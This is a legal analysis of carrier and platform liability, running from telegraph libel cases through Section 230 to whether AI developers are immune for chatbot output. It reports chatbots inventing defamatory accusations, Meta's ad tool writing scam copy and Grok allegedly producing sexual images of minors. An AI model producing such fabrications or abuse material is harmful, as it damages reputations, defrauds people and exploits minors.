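Witmer, in his dissent in *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co*, argued that the company needed no privilege because it had not published anything. One telegraph employee communicates a message to another, who communicates it to the recipient, but a telephone caller speaks directly to the listener. He compared the company to a firm that rents a typewriter to someone who writes libels on it, and thought that telling the firm about the libels would make no difference. Even if the company were a publisher, he would have given it the telegraph privilege, since it had no clear reason to know that Jackson was lying. Some of Anderson's own ministers had believed the stories.

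Witmer also worried about other customers' calls. If party workers telephoned voters to criticise an official, and the official complained that the script was false, he said the majority's rule would require the company to monitor the calls, investigate the claims and cut off the party if it found them untrue. He added that an award of damages would come too late to help a candidate.

In *Anderson v. New York Tel. Co* (1974), the New York Court of Appeals adopted Witmer's dissent. Two judges wrote separately that they would rest the decision solely on the lack of publication. They reasoned that a publisher had to have "a direct hand in disseminating the material", and that New York Telephone did not, "whether it had notice" or not.

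### Why access mattered more than being a carrier

Western Union and New York Telephone were both common carriers, but only Western Union could be liable for a customer's libel, because its staff had to read each message and pass it on, whereas a telephone call went through without any employee hearing it. In these cases, a company's liability grew with its employees' involvement in the message. The telephone company had no liability for Jackson's recordings. A telegraph company whose clerks glanced at a message while counting the words could be liable only if they knew or had reason to know that something was wrong. The Bridgeton clerks understood the bets and helped to compose them, which exposed their employer to a criminal conviction.

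Access here means handling the content as part of the work of carrying it. Knowing the content was not enough to make a company liable, since Anderson lost even though the area manager had listened to the recording. The Minnesota judges similarly said in 1899 that Western Union would not have been liable if the New Ulm operator had read Peterson's telegram and done nothing more with it. The Fourth Circuit gave this handling less weight in 1952, when it held that under South Carolina law a message passing between a company's employees was not a publication, so Western Union risked liability there only if an outsider read it. The clerks' reading still mattered, because it could give the company reason to know that the sender had no privilege.

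The appeal court that sided with Anderson read the telegraph cases better. The privilege was justified because companies had to send many messages quickly, which didn't prevent a company from looking into one complaint over six weeks. Witmer's example of a political telephone campaign is also quite different, because Jackson advertised his recordings on the radio and anyone could hear them without intruding on a private call. Witmer's argument about truth was stronger. Jackson would have vouched for his stories, and the company was no better able than anyone else to find out whether he was right. An AI developer faces the same difficulty when someone tells it that its model is repeating a falsehood.

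*Anderson* also influenced cases about online services. In a 1998 opinion reproduced by FindLaw, a New York appeal court called it "the key case" and cleared Prodigy of liability for an e-mail and some bulletin board posts. A 1999 English decision, listed in the case summary *Anderson v New York Telephone Co*, cited it but still held that an internet provider that redistributed other people's posts was a publisher at common law.

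### Cutting off a line when the police write

Legislators sometimes wanted carriers to act on content. In 1961 Congress addressed the problem that had arisen in Bridgeton by making the police responsible for identifying illegal betting. Under the act, which govinfo reproduces, a law enforcement agency can notify a carrier in writing that someone is using its facilities to send or receive gambling information illegally across state lines. The carrier must then stop providing the facilities after giving the customer reasonable notice. The carrier is not liable for damages for complying, and the customer can ask a court to keep or restore the line. The current text of 18 U.S.C. 1084(d), available on FindLaw, keeps this scheme. Wisconsin has a similar law for state-regulated carriers.

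In *Telephone News System, Inc. v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co.* (1963), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois recounted the provision's history. An early draft of the bill would have punished telephone companies for supplying lines that they intended gamblers to use. Congress dropped this, and the court thought it reasonable to make the police responsible because utilities were "less well equipped to investigate". The customer in the case ran a recorded horse racing information service. In April 1962 the Justice Department wrote to Illinois Bell, which told the customer two days later that its service would end on May 5. The customer sued on May 4, and a judge ordered the company to keep the line open until the court ruled. At the hearing, the telephone company and the government had to prove that the use was illegal. They did, and the court upheld the statute.

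Jackson's recordings and the racing service used much the same technology, and each telephone company knew about the complaint against its customer. Illinois Bell had to act because the notice came from a public authority, which then had to defend its accusation in court. Anderson's complaint was private, and no one had ruled on it.

The protection for carriers is generous. In *Tollin v. Diamond State Telephone Co* (1968), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware dismissed a claim for damages by a sports information service that had lost its telephone line in November 1966, more than seven years after the state's Attorney General first wrote to the company. The final letter did not cite the federal statute or mention gambling, but the judge read it together with the earlier letters and found that it substantially met the statute's requirements. A company that receives such a letter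 has little reason to question it, since it owes no damages for cutting off an innocent customer. The Illinois court acknowledged that the customer couldn't recover damages from the government either, so the only real protection is to go to court before the line is cut off.

### Dial-a-porn

Congress took a different approach to "dial-a-porn", recorded or live sexual messages that callers paid for through their telephone bills. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Telecommunications Offenses Described* names these services as a target of the federal law on obscene calls. *47 USC 223* makes it a crime for anyone to knowingly let others use a telephone facility under their control for obscene commercial calls. It also requires some carriers to block, as far as technically feasible, both obscene calls and indecent calls that are available to minors, unless the subscriber has asked for access in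 writing.

A carrier can comply with the law on indecent messages without listening to calls. Under the Federal Communications Commission's rule, reproduced by FindLaw, a provider of such messages who wants a defence against prosecution must tell the carrier in writing what kind of service it runs and check callers' ages, for example by requiring a credit card or an access code. A carrier is protected from lawsuits if it relies in good faith on a provider's failure to give notice, or if it blocks a service in good faith, although a blocked provider can still ask a court to rule that its messages are not the kind that the law restricts.

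The duty to block applies only if the carrier bills its subscribers for the messages and passes some of the money on to the provider. A company that only connects the call doesn't have this duty, even if the content is identical. Congress based the duty on billing, whereas the courts in the defamation cases had looked at what a company's employees read and repeated.

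## How did online services get immunity without neutrality?

The online services that Americans dialled into in the early 1990s had more control over what they carried than telephone companies, which could refuse to connect a call but could not delete part of a conversation. CompuServe, Prodigy and America Online (AOL) stored customers' messages on bulletin boards that thousands of people could read. No law required them to carry every message, so they could remove any they disliked. When people began to sue over online libels, judges had to decide whether these companies were more like bookshops or newspapers, and the first two rulings made it risky to remove anything.

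### CompuServe and Prodigy

CompuServe offered more than 150 forums and hired an outside firm to run the one on journalism. That forum carried Rumorville, an independent company's daily newsletter about broadcasting. In 1990 Robert Blanchard developed a competitor called Skuttlebut. He alleged that Rumorville had called Skuttlebut a "new start-up scam" and said that his previous employer had "bounced" him. He and his company, Cubby, sued CompuServe for libel.

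A federal judge in New York ruled for CompuServe in 1991 without a trial. His opinion, which the course reader *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?* reprints, compares the service to a library. The publisher of the newsletter Rumorville uploaded each issue straight to subscribers, so CompuServe could not read it first. The judge relied on a 1959 Supreme Court decision in favour of a bookseller, which reasoned that a shop owner who had to inspect every book would stock very few. He therefore treated CompuServe as a distributor, liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamatory statements, and the plaintiff, Blanchard, had no evidence that it did.

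Prodigy marketed itself to families, and one of its executives had publicly compared it to a newspaper that chooses which letters to print. Prodigy's software scanned every posting for offensive language, and contractors called Board Leaders enforced the company's guidelines. They could delete a message and send its author a prewritten explanation such as "bad taste". In October 1994 an unidentified user of Money Talk, Prodigy's financial board, accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president, Daniel Porush, of criminal fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy.

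The trial judge in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Ain (1995), held that Prodigy was a publisher, even though it had pointed out that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand. He agreed with the CompuServe ruling and thought bulletin boards should generally have the same status as bookshops, but found that Prodigy's "own policies, technology and staffing decisions" had taken it out of that category. Prodigy's contract stated that Board Leaders were not its agents, but after looking at how closely it supervised them, Ain found that the Money Talk leader was its agent.

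The two services were more alike than the results suggest. CompuServe's contractor also had the power to edit and delete, under standards that CompuServe set. But CompuServe had not advertised this power, and nobody had used it on Rumorville.

Prodigy had not yet lost the case, since a trial still had to settle whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had taken enough care (MediaLawLetter, 1995). The trial never happened, as Stratton Oakmont agreed in October 1995 to drop its $200 million claim and not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to have the ruling overturned, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (*Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements*, 1995).

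### Why the rulings punished moderation

Suppose users post a hundred libels in a day. A service that reads nothing leaves them all up and isn't liable until someone complains. A service whose staff look for libels and remove ninety-nine is a publisher, so it can be liable for the one they missed, and the easiest way for it to reduce that risk is to stop looking.

The Fourth Circuit had avoided this problem in 1952, when it refused to draw any unfavourable inference from Western Union's rule against sending libellous telegrams, whereas Ain treated Prodigy's guidelines as evidence against the company.

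He considered the objection that other services would give up moderating, and answered that customers who wanted a family-friendly service would pay enough to cover the extra risk. This may be true of swearing, which bothers paying subscribers. It is less convincing for libel, because the person whose reputation suffers may not be a customer, and would then have no way to reward the service for being careful.

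### Section 230

Members of Congress were already working on a bill about online indecency. In June 1995 Senator Coats said he did not want companies to be in a "catch-22 position" in which removing objectionable material made them publishers, and in August Representative Cox called the Prodigy ruling "backward". *Bargaining for Free Speech* (Candeub, 2020) quotes both. Section 230 became law in 1996.

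Section 230's main sentence bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Another provision protects a service that removes material in good faith because it considers the material obscene, violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material from government suppression. Neither provision depends on whether the service moderates, so CompuServe and Prodigy would both have won their cases under Section 230. The law excluded federal crimes, intellectual property and communications privacy from the immunity, and in 2018 Congress added exceptions for sex trafficking.

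Congress didn't require online services to be neutral in return for immunity. A neighbouring provision of the same 1996 legislation stated that nothing in it should be read as making online services common carriers. Section 230 itself requires services only to tell new customers that parental-control products are commercially available.

### Zeran and the end of liability on notice

The text left a gap, because it did not mention distributors. Kenneth Zeran's lawsuit turned on this omission.

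On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack, and told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts, and he couldn't change the number because he ran his business from it. He called AOL the same day. An employee promised to remove the post but said AOL would not publish a retraction. More posts appeared, and by April 30 he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. Then an Oklahoma City radio announcer read the advertisement on air and urged listeners to call him.

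Zeran argued that AOL was liable as a distributor from the moment he called. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument in the first federal appeals court ruling to interpret Section 230, as RCFP's *Court finds America Online protected from suit over content* (1997) noted. In *Zeran v. America Online*, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) reasoned that libel law treats everyone who takes part in spreading a statement as publishing it, so a distributor is a kind of publisher held to a more lenient standard. He added that a service that gets a complaint must decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post, which is a publisher's job.

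His practical argument was that every complaint would require a quick investigation and a legal judgment. Since a service could be liable for keeping a post but not for deleting one, it would delete whatever anyone complained about. Moderators would also find suspicious posts themselves, and each discovery would count as notice, so liability on notice would restore the disincentive to moderate that Congress had just removed.

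Stratton Oakmont illustrates the danger of deleting on request. Porush pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 1999. Under the rule Zeran wanted, Stratton Oakmont could have pressured Prodigy to remove warnings about the firm just by sending a letter.

Candeub thinks that *Zeran* went too far. "Publisher" can mean everyone who spreads a statement, or only the original publisher as opposed to a bookshop, and he expects Congress to speak clearly before leaving someone like Zeran without a remedy. He also argues that artificial intelligence has made screening easy, so the burden that worried Wilkinson no longer exists. That argument is weaker for libel than for some other content, because software can recognise a copy of a known film but cannot determine from an accusation of fraud whether the accused broker committed it.

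The facts of the case are a better argument against the ruling. Wilkinson was worried about services having to make difficult legal judgments, but his rule also applies when the judgment is easy, as it was for AOL, whose employee agreed at once that the post should go. The post's author was anonymous, and Zeran said that AOL's poor records made it impossible to trace him.

Some later courts went beyond *Zeran* and used the publisher provision to protect a service's decisions about which content to remove and how to rank the rest. In a 2011 case, a judge dismissed claims that the review site Yelp had manipulated its pages by removing some reviews and promoting others. Candeub objects that this reading makes the good-faith condition on removals pointless.

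| What the service does | 1991 and 1995 rulings | Candeub's reading of Section 230 | *Zeran* and later cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews nothing and carries a libel | Not liable without notice | Not liable without notice | Immune |
| Moderates but misses a libel | Can be liable as a publisher | Not liable without notice, if it moderates for a reason the statute lists | Immune |
| Leaves a libel up after a complaint | Can be liable | Can be liable | Immune |
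| Removes a lawful post | Not at issue | Protected if it acts in good faith for a listed reason | Immune, according to several California rulings |

### When a service helps to create the content

The immunity covers only information that someone else provided. Under the statute, anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information counts as a provider of it. On a loose reading, this definition would include every service that supplies a text box.

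The Ninth Circuit narrowed the immunity in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people who wanted to share a home. It required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to filter the listings they saw. Two fair housing groups said this was illegal discrimination. The court held that a service loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site therefore lost immunity for the compulsory questions and the filter, but kept it for the open comments box because it had not asked for the discriminatory preferences that some users typed there. The company won in 2012, when the same court decided that the housing law did not apply to choosing a roommate.

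An online service does not lose Section 230 immunity merely by paying for content. In 1997 AOL was paying the gossip columnist Matt Drudge $3,000 a month for his reports and had a contractual right to remove material that broke its rules. Drudge wrote that a White House aide, Sidney Blumenthal, had a history of spousal abuse, and retracted the story after Blumenthal's lawyer complained. A federal judge held in 1998 that Section 230 protected AOL, which had played no part in writing the story. In 2009 the Tenth Circuit denied immunity to a company that sold confidential telephone records. Outside researchers had obtained the records, but the company had solicited them, and obtaining them was illegal.

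### Was immunity ever the price of neutrality?

Candeub describes the history of common carriage as a deal in which the government gave carriers benefits, such as relief from liability, in exchange for obligations, such as a ban on discrimination. The public got a communications network open to everyone. In his view, Section 230 was "all carrot and no stick", and Facebook and Google still benefit from protection meant for much smaller companies. He would require large platforms not to discriminate without a valid business or technical reason, and would let users control more of what they see. Candeub discloses that he served as co-counsel in lawsuits against Twitter over its duty not to discriminate.

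The telegraph and telephone cases don't fit well with the idea that carriers received immunity in exchange for serving everyone. After 1893, Michigan's telegraph companies had a duty to serve and were also fully liable for carelessness. New York Telephone won Bishop Anderson's case because it had published nothing, and the court did not treat this as a reward for being open to everyone. Carriers' protection was also narrower than Section 230's. Western Union could lose its libel privilege if its clerks had reason to know that a sender was acting from spite, whereas AOL kept its immunity even after Zeran called to complain about the posts.

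Candeub admits that early carriers had a duty to serve and strict liability at the same time, and he says heavier liability was sometimes part of the deal. But if both heavier and lighter liability count as evidence of a bargain, it is hard to see what would count against one. The 1976 federal appeals decision he quotes in support describes a carrier that accepted "a special burden of care" in exchange for the right to seek the public's business, which is a bargain involving heavier liability rather than lighter.

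His best evidence is *Esteve*, which connected equal treatment with limited liability, though it came decades after the duty to serve. The libel cases also help him somewhat, since judges thought it unfair to punish a company for a message it had to accept. Companies that may refuse any message can't make that argument and have to rely on the practical reasons Wilkinson gave. So the history supports the weaker claim that a duty to carry is a good reason to excuse the carrier, but it doesn't show that legislatures granted immunity in return for neutrality.

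In *What's In a Name?*, the law professor Yoo argues against the bargain theory. He cites an 1837 Supreme Court decision about a bridge company for the rule that the government must spell out any such exchange when the company accepts the benefit, so a legislature can't add the obligation decades later. Yoo also thinks that calling a company a common carrier has little constitutional effect, because the First Amendment restricts laws that interfere with private speech and a legislature can't remove that protection by relabelling the speaker.

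Yoo thinks the only sound test of a common carrier is whether it offers to serve everyone without making individual decisions. He thinks social media companies fail this test because they make users accept terms of service and remove posts that break them. The weakness of this test is that a company could avoid a carrier's duties just by being selective. Volokh (2021), in *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?*, points out that railroads couldn't escape their duties by announcing that they would exclude some passengers by race. He writes that carrier status is "more than just a truth-in-advertising law". He adds that platforms make individual decisions about only a tiny fraction of posts, which puts them close to the traditional definition.

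Volokh considers a platform's functions separately. Hosting means delivering an author's posts to people who visit the author's page or subscribe to it. He finds it plausible, "though far from open-and-shut", that the law could forbid viewpoint discrimination in hosting, just as it stops a telephone company from cancelling the Ku Klux Klan's number. But when a platform recommends posts that users did not ask for, he thinks it has the same right to choose as a newspaper. He also raises the possibility of Congress offering immunity only for functions where a platform agrees to act as a carrier. Such an offer would meet Yoo's demand for explicit terms, although Yoo notes that the Constitution also limits the government's power to make a benefit depend on giving up free speech.

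Reid thinks the argument over the carrier label distracts from the real policy questions. He breaks it into who counts as a carrier, which rules a carrier must follow and what the First Amendment permits, and finds that the law gives no consistent answer to any of them. This is a useful warning, but someone who accepts it still has to decide whether a neutrality rule for a particular service would do more good than harm.

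Candeub also complained of a double standard, because broadband companies faced neutrality rules while social media companies did not. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit struck down the broadband rules, holding that the Federal Communications Commission had no authority to impose them.

### Moody v. NetChoice

In 2021 Florida and Texas tried to impose neutrality by statute. Florida barred large platforms from removing political candidates and required them to apply their standards consistently. Texas barred them from suppressing posts because of their viewpoint. Both statutes included findings that platforms were common carriers or were similar to them.

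The Eleventh Circuit rejected the carrier argument and kept most of Florida's law on hold. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law, but only one judge on the three-judge panel relied on common carriage, since the other judge in the majority declined to join that part of the opinion.

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (July 1, 2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the cases on both laws back because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, neither appeal court had considered the full range of activities that the laws covered. But the majority also gave guidance on the main dispute. According to Justia's summary of the case, a platform that selects and arranges other people's posts produces its own expression, and a state may not interfere with that expression to get a better balance of opinions. The digital rights group EFF read the decision as treating platforms like bookshops, art galleries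 and newspapers.

Readers disagree about how far the guidance goes. *Speech Nirvanas on the Internet*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, reads it as protecting content moderation in general and putting much of both laws in jeopardy. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online*, from the privacy organisation EPIC, argues that the majority clearly protected only the removal or demotion of posts that break a platform's own rules. The narrow reading has a good basis, since the majority expressly set aside feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. It also asked the lower courts to look separately at services such as direct messaging, which is much closer to a telephone service than a news feed is. Volokh's argument about hosting therefore still holds to some extent, although a neutrality rule for a curated feed now looks very hard to defend.

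*Moody* also created a problem for the platforms that won it. Section 230 protects them from liability for other people's information, but if a feed is the platform's own expression, a plaintiff can argue that the platform should be liable for it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit accepted this argument and let part of a mother's case go ahead. She said that TikTok's algorithm had recommended videos of a choking "challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it.

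The Fourth Circuit took the opposite view in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms* (2025). The daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting claimed that Facebook's algorithm helped radicalise the killer. The court held that arranging and ranking other people's posts is part of a publisher's ordinary work, even when an algorithm does it, and that Section 230 barred her claim.

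## Can a foundation model developer be a conduit?

The courts in *Anderson v. TikTok* and *M.P. v. Meta* disagreed about ranking, but in both cases someone other than the company had made the content. When a user asks ChatGPT a question, no other person writes the answer. To rely on Section 230, OpenAI would have to show that the answer was information "provided by another information content provider". Someone who is responsible for content only "in part" is still a provider of it, so the user and the developer can both be providers of the same sentence. If they are, the developer has no immunity for it.

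### Whose words are they?

In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, Carson (2026) argued against immunity before the Senate Commerce Committee. He argued that although a user supplies the prompt, the company is largely responsible for the text because it picked the training data, fine-tuned the model and set the terms on which it runs. In his view, the output of Claude or ChatGPT is therefore not the information of "another". Carson heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules for AI.

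Defenders of immunity answer that a model only recombines what other people have written. Jess Miers made this argument on Techdirt in 2023, and Henderson and colleagues accept that it may have some merit when a model reproduces passages of its training data. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, argue instead that the output depends on what the user types, and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful.

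How good these arguments are depends on the reply. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a local builder has ever cheated his customers.

The chatbot might search the web, find a forum post accusing the builder of taking a deposit and vanishing, and reproduce it word for word, much as a search engine does. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google when extracts in its search results wrongly suggested that a man had committed a crime, because all the text came from other people's pages. Henderson and colleagues therefore think that a model restricted to quoting has a good chance of immunity. They make an exception for quotations that do harm because of their new context, as when one such model, asked what to do during a seizure, returned the "Do Not Do This" part of a medical website. The exception is sensible but hard to reconcile with *O'Kroley*,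 where the false impression also came from how Google's software had arranged the extracts.

More often the chatbot would fetch several pages and write its own summary, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. If three customers complained about the builder and the chatbot accurately reports this in its own words, the damaging content came from the customers, and the material contribution test from *Roommates.com* favours the developer. If the chatbot confuses him with another builder, the error that damages him came from the chatbot. A court would have to compare the summary with its sources to tell which had happened. American courts had not yet done so by August 2026, when *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, described AI summaries as an issue of first impression.

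According to Techdirt, the Regional Court of Munich treated Google's AI Overview, the generated text above its search results, as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction. The overview had confused two Munich publishers with other companies and linked them to scams and subscription traps, a connection that none of its cited pages made. Germany has no Section 230, so the ruling is only a guide to how judges may see the facts. It also does not settle how the court would have treated an accurate summary of someone else's libel.

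The chatbot might also find nothing and still write that the builder went to prison for fraud in 2019. The case for immunity is weakest here. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that a developer can't attribute a falsehood to others if the plaintiff proves that it existed nowhere before the chatbot produced it. The article borrows a point from Volokh, that people also build sentences from words and patterns they have met, and that doesn't excuse their libels. During the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that a system that "generates poetry" goes beyond picking or choosing content and isn't protected. Two of the statute's drafters have taken the same view. None of this binds a court, but reading "another" to cover an accusation no other person had made would be odd.

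Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that judges would keep extending Section 230 as far as possible. Carson has a similar fear, because *Zeran* showed how far a court may go when Congress has left a gap. He urged the Senate to pass a bill by Senators Hawley and Durbin that would exclude generative AI from Section 230 immunity. An earlier Hawley bill had failed after Senator Cruz objected.

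In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT invented a story accusing him of embezzlement. OpenAI could have tested whether Section 230 protects model developers, but it won in May 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds without invoking the statute. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, suggests that AI companies are afraid to raise Section 230 because a judge might decide that model output isn't speech at all, which would also remove their First Amendment protection. OpenAI may also simply have had a better defence.

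Finally, the user might type the accusation himself and ask the chatbot to turn it into a letter. If the letter only repeats his words, the developer resembles the firm in Judge Witmer's example that rents a typewriter to a libeller. But a chatbot usually adds something, and one American judge has had to separate a customer's words from a model's.

### The adverts that Meta helped to write

*Bouck v. Meta* arose from a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap share and then sell their own holdings. The fraudsters in this case recruited victims through Facebook and Instagram adverts with fake endorsements from well-known financiers. The victims alleged that the fraudsters had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that uses generative AI to write variations on an advertiser's text.

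*Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a Reuters journalist's test of Meta's AI tool for advertisers. The journalist asked for an advert aimed at people "interested in making 10% weekly returns". The tool repeated that line but also wrote new ones, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady income from a "proven system". In March 2026 Judge Seeborg, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, relied on this test when he refused to dismiss a case against Meta under Section 230. He held that such language was Meta's creation even though scammers had inspired it.

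Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta* on the same day. The plaintiffs were investment advisers and other professionals whom the fake adverts showed endorsing Chinese penny stocks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026). They complained only that Meta's algorithms had helped spread the adverts. Since the scammers alone had written the lies, Section 230 protected Meta.

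Baran and colleagues object to *Bouck* because Meta's writing tool, like the tools that choose which of an advertiser's pictures to show, works the same way whatever the advertiser's purpose. That is true, but Section 230 immunity depends on who created the information, and of these tools only the writing tool creates any. Western Union's clerks in Bridgeton, like the writing tool, changed the content when they reworded customers' bets.

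Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) offers a broad reading of *Bouck*, under which Section 230 immunity would cover little that a model produces beyond verbatim copying. A narrower reading fits the material contribution test better, because a tool that corrects the spelling in a fraudulent advert writes something new without making the advert fraudulent.

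In June 2026 Seeborg dismissed the victims' case on a ground that followed from their earlier win. If Meta had itself made false statements that led people to buy shares, the claim was one of securities fraud, and a 1998 federal statute bars such class actions under state law. A second judge used the same reasoning against two similar lawsuits in July. The statute would not block the builder's claim, which has nothing to do with shares. *Bouck* was decided on the victims' allegations, so nobody has proved how much of any advert Meta's software wrote.

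| What the chatbot returns | For immunity | Against immunity | Closest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word quotation | All the text is someone else's | A new setting can change its meaning | *O'Kroley*: immune |
| Summary of retrieved pages | An accurate summary adds nothing harmful | Errors and false connections are the model's | None in the US; Munich held Google responsible for a false one |
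| Invented accusation | The model recombines others' text | Nobody else made the accusation | None on Section 230; OpenAI did not raise it in *Walters* |
| Text the user dictated | The words are the user's | The model may add its own | *Bouck*: no immunity, at the pleading stage, for added words |

### When software does the reading

Telephone companies escaped liability for libel partly because no employee heard the calls. A model processes every word of a conversation, and the developer's filters often scan it again. In *Bouck*, Meta argued that it had not known about the fraud because software had reviewed the adverts. Judge Seeborg called this argument "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use software. He thought some adverts were so absurd that a jury could infer from their passing review that Meta had actual knowledge of the fraud.

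Tushnet's blog objects that this punishes Meta for having automated review instead of no review, the same problem the Prodigy ruling created. Eric Goldman's blog adds that the judge never properly considered when a machine can "know" something. Both criticisms are fair, but if using software always removed knowledge, a company that scanned every message would be safer from liability than a telegraph company whose clerk had glanced at one. Under Seeborg's approach, a developer that filters its outputs could not claim to be as unaware of their content as a telephone company is of its customers' calls.

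In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), however, a judge in the same district held that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses generative AI to moderate other people's posts.

Henderson and colleagues also point out that a developer that hires contractors to write good answers for training starts to look like a company producing its own material, whereas one that relies on user ratings can argue that the model's behaviour comes from third parties. The more careful developer therefore has the weaker claim to immunity. The paper proposes reading Section 230's good-faith provision to ensure that trying to remove false statements never increases a developer's liability. A Daily Journal article replies that the provision assumes a company is moderating someone else's material. The wording supports this reply, although the proposal would fit Congress's reason for passing the law.

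### The cost of being sued

Another argument for immunity rests on the cost of litigation, not on who wrote the words. Cistulli, in *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, a comment in a University of Chicago law journal, worries about start-ups that build generative AI into their products. According to the estimates she cites, asking a court to dismiss a case early costs $15,000 to $80,000, and taking it from discovery through trial can cost more than $500,000. A small company may settle a weak claim because it can't afford to defend itself. Cistulli thinks that broad exceptions to Section 230 would strengthen the largest firms, which can afford these costs.

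This is a good reason to protect small deployers, but a poor reason to treat OpenAI's or Google's output as someone else's. Cistulli would scale a company's obligations to its capacity and the risk its system poses. Section 230 may also spare companies less litigation than it used to. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that it is a defence to liability and does not protect a company from being sued. Mike Masnick argues on Techdirt that quick dismissal was the whole point of the law. Even without that ruling, a dispute about how much of a summary came from its sources would be hard to end quickly.

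### Does a developer serve everyone alike?

Developers can't argue, as Western Union could, that they had to accept a message, because they may refuse almost anything. A carrier could also have imposed some of the 127 restrictions that Klyman found in developers' policies. Western Union could turn away a plainly obscene telegram, and Illinois Bell could cut off an illegal betting service after the Justice Department wrote to it. But some developers restricted political content or medical advice, and a carrier could not refuse most of what people write on those subjects, because it is lawful.

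New York's telegraph law let a company refuse dispatches from a competing line, even though terms that keep out competitors look like the clearest breach of a carrier's duty. Legislators decided how far a telegraph company's duty went, and it always had exceptions.

Under Yoo's test, a company is a common carrier if it serves all comers without making individual decisions. Developers aren't common carriers by this test, because they make customers accept terms and their models decline particular requests. Volokh's objection that such a test would let companies opt out of their duties still applies. But his comparison of social media platforms with carriers relied on how few posts the platforms judge individually. It doesn't extend to developers, because their training affects all of a model's answers, not only its refusals.

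The case for imposing a duty to serve is also weaker than it was for telegraphy. Western Union had few rivals, whereas several developers now compete under widely different rules, so a customer turned away by one may find another that will accept the work. That could change if one developer pulled far ahead or if all of them adopted the same rules.

If Congress wanted to impose a duty to serve, equal access would be the workable version. Congress could require a developer that sells access through an API to publish its prices and accept any lawful customer, much as the Communications Act does for telephone companies. That act forbids only unreasonable discrimination, so under a similar rule a developer might still be able to justify giving its most dangerous capabilities to vetted organisations first.

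Neutral treatment of messages is much harder to apply to a chatbot. A telephone company can treat two callers' opinions alike because the callers supply them, but when a user asks a chatbot whether abortion should be legal, the model itself produces any opinion in the answer. The developer can train it to argue one side, set out both or decline, and each is a choice about content. *Moody* suggests that courts might protect such choices as the developer's own expression. However, Crowell & Moring notes that Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion in *Moody*, questioned when an algorithm stops carrying out a human editorial choice. That leaves some doubt about whether the protection would cover choices that nobody at the company specifically made.

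### Who offers immunity, and who demands neutrality?

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations to Congress. Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) traces it to an executive order of the previous December. Crossan, Franco and Serafino's *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that it is nonbinding and that it warns against open-ended liability. The administration asked Congress to override some state AI laws and, as Tran reports, advised against letting states penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

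This would put developers in a position like a telephone company's. If a fraudster used a model to write scam letters, a victim could sue the fraudster but could not sue the developer under state law. Tran thinks the proposal would remove the need to settle whether Section 230 protects AI companies. It would do so for the scam letters but not for the builder, because the user who asked about him did nothing unlawful, so the developer would have no third party to blame for the invented conviction.

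The lawsuits over Grok, xAI's chatbot, would be harder to classify. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) reports that three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that four other people have proposed a class action over sexualised images. If the allegations are right, users asked for the images and the model made them. xAI could argue that third parties used Grok unlawfully, and the plaintiffs could answer that a properly designed model would have refused.

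The White House would let states keep enforcing their child protection and consumer laws, but Tran finds it unclear how those laws would fit with a ban on liability for third parties' conduct. California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have crisis-prevention protocols, and Tran expects narrow duties like this to survive. A broader duty to keep monitoring users would be more vulnerable, because a developer could argue that the state was punishing it for what its users did.

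In testimony two days before the White House published its framework, Carson criticised earlier proposals to override state law without replacing it with a federal standard. He called this a repeat of Section 230, because courts would stop developing rules for AI before anyone knew which rules were needed. The framework contains some federal duties, such as age checks for services that minors are likely to use, but it offers developers protection without requiring them to serve everyone alike.

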